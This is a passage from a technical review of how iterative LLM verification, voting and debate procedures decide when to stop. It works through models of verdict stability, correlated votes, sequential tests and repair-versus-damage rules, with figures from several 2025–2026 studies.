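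They also don't report whether verdicts that settled in round 3 were right more often than those that settled later. Even a large difference would need careful interpretation, because verdicts on easy solutions tend to be both stable and correct. Checking for a unanimous first vote might identify the same solutions with five calls instead of fifteen.

### When an unchanged verdict is evidence

The two-state model of verdicts shows what stability can reveal. Here a is the share of first verdicts that are right, and r and d are again the chances that a re-check corrects a wrong verdict or spoils a right one. A right verdict survives n re-checks with probability (1 − d)^n, and a wrong one stays the same with probability (1 − r)^n. (This treats every change from a wrong verdict as a correction, as it must be when the only options are accept and reject.) The odds that an unchanged verdict is right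 are therefore

a / (1 − a) × ((1 − d) / (1 − r))^n

Each re-check that leaves a verdict unchanged makes it more likely to be right if the chance of correcting a wrong verdict (r) is larger than the chance of overturning a right one (d), and less likely if r is smaller than d. If 60% of first verdicts are right (a = 0.6), r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, verdicts that stay the same through two re-checks are right 0.486 / (0.486 + 0.196) = 71% of the time. With r = d = 0.1, the figure is 0.486 / (0.486 + 0.324) = 60%, the same as for first verdicts, so two unchanged re-checks give no reason for more confidence.

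The table covers these two cases and three others, all with 60% of first verdicts right.

| Case | Unchanged for three rounds | Right among these | Right among all verdicts in round 3 | Right if unchanged for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3, d = 0.1 | 68% | 71% | 70% | 94% |
| r = d = 0.1 | 81% | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| Anchored: r = 0.03, d = 0.01 | 96% | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| Mixed: r = 0.6 or 0, d = 0.1 | 72% | 68% | 66% | 54% |
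| Fresh verdict each round: r = 0.6, d = 0.4 | 28% | 77% | 60% | 98% |

Even in the favourable first case, verdicts that stay the same for three rounds are right only slightly more often than those that change at least once (71% against 66%). Most of the rise in accuracy from 60% comes from the corrections, so a program would get nearly all of it by running three rounds and ignoring whether the verdict changed.

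Verdicts that stay the same can be more likely to be right even when further rounds lower overall accuracy. Suppose 90% of first verdicts are right, with r = 0.3 and d = 0.1 as before. Accuracy falls to 80% by round 3, but the verdicts that never changed are right 94% of the time. Among those that changed, only 34% are right in round 3, although 77% were right in round 1. Here, a program could use the rounds to find doubtful cases, but it should then return the first verdict or send the solution to an expert instead of returning the latest verdict.

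The third row describes a verifier anchored on its earlier reasoning. It is still three times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, but it rarely changes a verdict at all. Nearly all its verdicts are stable, yet they are barely more accurate than at the start. Rapid convergence can therefore be a warning sign. Zeng and colleagues found this kind of persistence when models revised wrong answers.

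Guo and colleagues' verifiers also rarely changed their verdicts. When all five agree in round 1, the procedure stops after round 3 only if none of ten re-checks changes the verdict. For that to happen on 68% of solutions, the average re-check could change a verdict only about 4% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because a split first vote leaves more room for changes. We can't tell from the average number of rounds whether the verifiers mainly changed wrong verdicts. If they did, stability would still suggest that a verdict is right. Otherwise, the stopping rule mostly detected that the verifiers had read their own earlier arguments.

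The fourth row is the earlier mixed case, where the verifier never corrects its mistakes on half of the solutions. Verdicts unchanged for three rounds are right 68% of the time, but those unchanged for ten are right only 54%, because the verifier's permanent mistakes outlast many of its correct verdicts. Raising q improves accuracy up to a point and then lowers it. That point depends on how many errors the verifier can't recognise at all.

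A verdict can also stay the same while the reasons for it change. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of language models that audit whether texts follow instructions, reports that verdicts were over 99% stable in every condition, while the reasoning behind them varied a great deal. A program could require the alleged error to stay the same as well as the step number, but self-checking weakens that test because each verifier can see and copy its previous explanation.

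Rewording the question would be a harder test of a settled verdict than repeating it. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates stability under repeated calls from stability under reworded prompts, and finds that a judge can become more stable in one way while becoming less stable in the other. Guo and colleagues use the same wording in every round after the first, so their procedure does not directly measure how much a settled verdict depends on the wording.

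### Consecutive passes by fresh verifiers

Consecutive agreements mean something different when each verifier does not see the earlier verdicts. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, describe a system that solved five of that year's six olympiad problems. A model writes and improves a solution, a verifier lists critical errors and gaps in the justification, and the model revises the solution. This cycle repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times in a row, and abandons it if serious problems persist across revisions.

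Accepting a solution only after five consecutive passes is pessimistic aggregation with five votes. Suppose a verifier misses the error in a wrong solution 30% of the time. If the five passes are independent, the solution gets through all of them with probability 0.3^5, or 0.2%. Now suppose that the verifier accepts the solution once and then re-examines its own acceptance four times, with a 10% chance of finding the error each time. It accepts the wrong solution all five times with probability 0.3 × 0.9^4, or 20%. Both cases involve five consecutive passes, but a false acceptance is about 80 times as likely in the second.

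The last row of the table shows fresh verdicts, for which r = a and d = 1 − a because each verdict's chance of being right doesn't depend on the one before it. Three matching fresh verdicts are right 77% of the time, more often than in any of the self-checking cases, even though the third verdict is no more accurate on average than the first. But the first three verdicts match for only 28% of solutions, so a program that requires agreement will need many more calls.

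Huang and Yang say that their verifier rarely misses a critical error, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed. This is their impression from long use, and they report no error rates. They also ran the model at a temperature of 0.1 to limit random errors. A low temperature tends to make repeated passes more alike, so five passes may provide much less evidence than five independent ones.

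A common way to express the loss is an effective number of votes, which *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses for panels of language models:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of votes and φ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. With φ = 0.5, five passes count as 1.7 independent ones. If the fifteen verdicts from three rounds of self-checking by five verifiers had an average correlation of 0.8, they would count as 1.2 independent ones.

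Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a separate judging model was confidently wrong. General-purpose language models gave the same answer as that model in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% that their usual tendencies would predict. The sample was limited to the most confident errors, and human raters had disagreed about many of them, so some of the "errors" may be disputed labels. Across all of the judging model's errors, agreement exceeded the predicted rate by a smaller margin, between 8.6 and 34.2 percentage points.

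Agreement between separate attempts at a task has similar limits. In *VeriHarness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each of a set of office-type agent tasks. When the attempts agreed on a value, graders judged it wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common value was right only 47% of the time. Agreement was therefore a useful but unreliable sign that a value was right. This evidence applies only indirectly to verdicts, because the attempts produced answers.

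Huang and Yang's loop adds a further risk. Each revision gives a wrong solution another chance to pass, so a threshold that looks strict for a single solution can be lenient over a long search. Suppose the verifier misses a subtle error 60% of the time. One wrong version passes five independent checks with probability 7.8%, but at least one of ten such versions passes with probability 55%.

### Stopping a vote early

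Parallel voting can also stop early, and several of the rules for doing so resemble Guo and colleagues' rule. One is ESC, which *BARS* (2026) includes in a comparison of such methods. ESC draws independent samples one at a time and stops when the last w agree. If that never happens, it returns the most common answer after a maximum number of samples. If each accept-or-reject verdict has a 60% chance of being right and w = 3, three matching verdicts at the start are right 77% of the time. The figure falls to 73% if the program keeps sampling until three in a row agree, because waiting gives a run of wrong verdicts more chances to occur.

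Other rules stop once the remaining votes can't change the winner. *EMS* (2026) first calls just over half of the voters, then adds one at a time until it reaches that point. With five verifiers, three matching verdicts are enough. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, this takes 3.3 calls on average instead of five, and the outcome is always the same as with all five. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) derives an exact test of this kind for votes with many possible answers.

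A program can save more samples by accepting a small risk that further sampling would change the majority. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains a 2023 rule that estimates the chance that the current leader would keep its majority if sampling went on forever. If the leader has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the leader's true share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and the program stops once enough of that distribution lies above one half. Three votes to none give a probability of 93.75% and four to none give 96.9%, so a 95% threshold requires at least four matching verdicts.

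All these probabilities are of matching the verdict of a larger vote. *MARS* (2026), which stops parallel chains of reasoning before they finish, states that its guarantee is relative to the full vote and not to the truth. Similarly, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict of 50 trials, which could itself be wrong. If most of a verifier's passes miss an error, an efficient stopping rule reaches the wrong verdict in fewer passes.

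With labelled examples, a program can decide when to stop by measuring errors. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) adds a judge to a panel only if the judge reduces errors on a validation set by at least a set threshold. On LLMBar, a test of how well judges compare responses to instructions, a small threshold reduced the average number of calls from 3.46 to 3.08, while accuracy went from 73.3% to 74.7%. Adding duplicates of existing judges brought no gain, although a rule based only on agreement would have counted each duplicate as further confirmation.

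### Stopping a debate

In debates, too, convergence may or may not indicate a correct answer. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, measures whether it does before relying on it. After each round, a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how closely the debaters agree. The method then applies the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that collects observations until they clearly favour one of two hypotheses.

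The two hypotheses are that the debate has converged on a right answer and that it hasn't. Morandi uses 40 labelled questions per task to estimate how the agreement scores are distributed under each hypothesis. After every round, a program adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods to a running total. It stops when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, or after eight rounds. The threshold is log(0.95 / 0.05), which corresponds to target error rates of 5%.

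Three models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, debated about 200 questions from each of two benchmarks.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32.0 |

On the word problems of GSM8K, the judge's agreement scores averaged 0.85 for right answers and 0.38 for wrong ones, and the test nearly always stopped after one round. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the debaters converged, but the scores averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones. Because the scores didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the test ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions.

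The calibration is weak, though, because at these accuracies 40 questions would include about two wrong answers on MMLU and fewer than one on GSM8K, so the estimates for wrong answers must rest on very few debates. A simple vote also did at least as well as the sequential test on both tasks with fewer calls, which leaves little for a stopping rule to improve.

Morandi also simulated a rule that stops once the agreement score changes by no more than 0.05 between rounds. It identified the true hypothesis 50.1% of the time, which is about chance. This isn't strong evidence against stability in general, because the simulation drew each round's score independently from a fixed distribution, so two similar scores in a row could provide almost no information. Real rounds depend on one another, which can also raise the sequential test's error rates. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.6 between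 successive rounds, they rose from under 2% to about 7%, above the 5% target. Self-checking could produce even stronger correlations, since each verifier rereads its own verdict.

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, stop a debate when the answers are concentrated enough in a single round. They measure the spread with Shannon entropy, where p_i is the share of debaters who choose answer i:

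H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The debate ends once H falls below a threshold that rises with the number of debaters n:

θ = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n))

H_max is the entropy when all possible answers are equally common. For accept-or-reject verdicts from five verifiers, θ is 0.50. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72, so the rule would require unanimity. With ten possible answers, as in locating the first error in a nine-step solution, θ rises to 1.67. A split of two, two and one has an entropy of 1.52, so the rule would stop even though two verdicts are tied for first.

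The entropy rule did best with many debaters and many options. With seven copies of the small model Phi-4 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it scored 45.0% and used 3,150 tokens per question. Stopping at the first majority scored 43.2% with 4,801 tokens, and waiting for unanimity scored 43.0% with 6,727. The differences in accuracy are small for a test with 100 questions, but the reduction in tokens is substantial. On yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the seven debaters were about equally accurate under all three rules, and the entropy rule used slightly more tokens than the majority rule. The entropy rule would therefore probably help more with finding the first error, which has many possible answers, than with judging whole solutions, which has only two.

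When to stop and which answer to return are separate decisions, and *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to make both. With Llama 3.1 8B as the debaters, the moderator averaged 57.3% over five benchmarks. The average was 52.3% when the moderator chose only when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and 51.9% when it chose only the answer after a fixed three rounds. Guo and colleagues' procedure most closely resembles the majority-vote version, since it returns the majority answer when its conditions hold.

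### Weighing repair against damage

VRR-Stop, the method of Wu and colleagues, bases the decision to stop on whether another round is likely to do more good than harm, rather than on stability. It is used in loops that rewrite a solution, so its results are indirect evidence about verdicts, but the same reasoning applies to them.

The method uses four error rates. Two describe the verifier: the chance that it accepts a wrong solution and the chance that it rejects a correct one. The other two describe the rewriting: the chance α that a repair makes a wrong solution correct, and the chance β that it makes a correct one wrong. In each round the verifier judges the solution eight times. From the number of acceptances and the verifier's error rates, a program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability b that the solution is correct. The expected gain from one more repair is

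(1 − b)α − bβ

The program stops when this is zero or less, which happens once b reaches α / (α + β). The boundary depends only on the repairer, but the verifier's errors affect how well the program can estimate b.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 GSM8K problems with the small model Qwen2.5-3B. To make repair likely to do harm, they changed numbers or conditions in the repairer's copy of the problem but not in the verifier's. Repair then fixed 32% of wrong solutions and made 79% of correct ones wrong, so the boundary was 0.29. Five forced repairs reduced the share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 11.6%, while VRR-Stop reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs.

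Most of that lead comes from a weak baseline, which rewrites every solution five times even if all the checks accept it. The gain over making no repairs was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 4.8. A plain rule that stops when a majority of the eight checks accept the solution scored 69.0%, close to the 69.4% that VRR-Stop scored when Wu and colleagues gave it the true error rates. The scores are similar because, with those rates, VRR-Stop's formula leads to a first repair only if four or fewer of the eight checks accept the solution, just as the majority rule does. The ordinary version did better partly because it underestimated false acceptances. It therefore gave the solutions a higher probability of being correct and repaired less, which happened to work better in this test.

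The table shows the percentage of correct solutions in this and three other GSM8K tests. VRR-Guard is a more cautious fallback that replaces a solution only if the new version gets at least five more acceptances out of eight.

| Test | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered problem | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal problem | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
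| Mistral-7B, altered problem | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, altered problem | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

When the problem statement was intact, repair seldom made a solution worse, and always running five rounds beat both stopping methods. But the chance of fixing a wrong solution fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because earlier rounds had already fixed the easy errors. A method that assumes constant rates will therefore overestimate the value of late rounds.

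The collapse with Llama has a different cause. Its verifier accepted correct solutions only three percentage points more often than wrong ones. VRR-Stop estimates the verifier's error rates without labels by looking for two groups of solutions with different acceptance rates, and here the groups were almost indistinguishable. VRR-Stop badly underestimated how often the verifier rejected correct solutions, so it kept repairing solutions that were already right. VRR-Guard avoided this, but Wu and colleagues chose its five-vote margin by trying different margins on the same saved test runs, so its results may be somewhat optimistic.

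For verdicts, the corresponding boundary is the two-state model's limit, which is 75% with r = 0.3 and d = 0.1. If the first verdict is right 60% of the time, the probability that the current verdict is right rises to 71% after three unchanged rounds and 76% after four, so a program that ignored cost would use q = 4. But for verdicts that have stayed the same for three rounds, a fourth would raise expected accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, and a user who pays for each call might well stop at three.

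Guo and colleagues' rule needs no estimates of r and d, so it is easy to use, but it applies the same q to every verifier. Wu and colleagues estimated their repair rates from at most 300 labelled pairs of solutions before and after a repair. A similar number of labelled verdict changes would give a rough idea of whether a particular verifier's stable verdicts are more likely to be right. If r and d are equal, the boundary is 50%, and any verifier whose first verdict is right more than half the time should keep that verdict.
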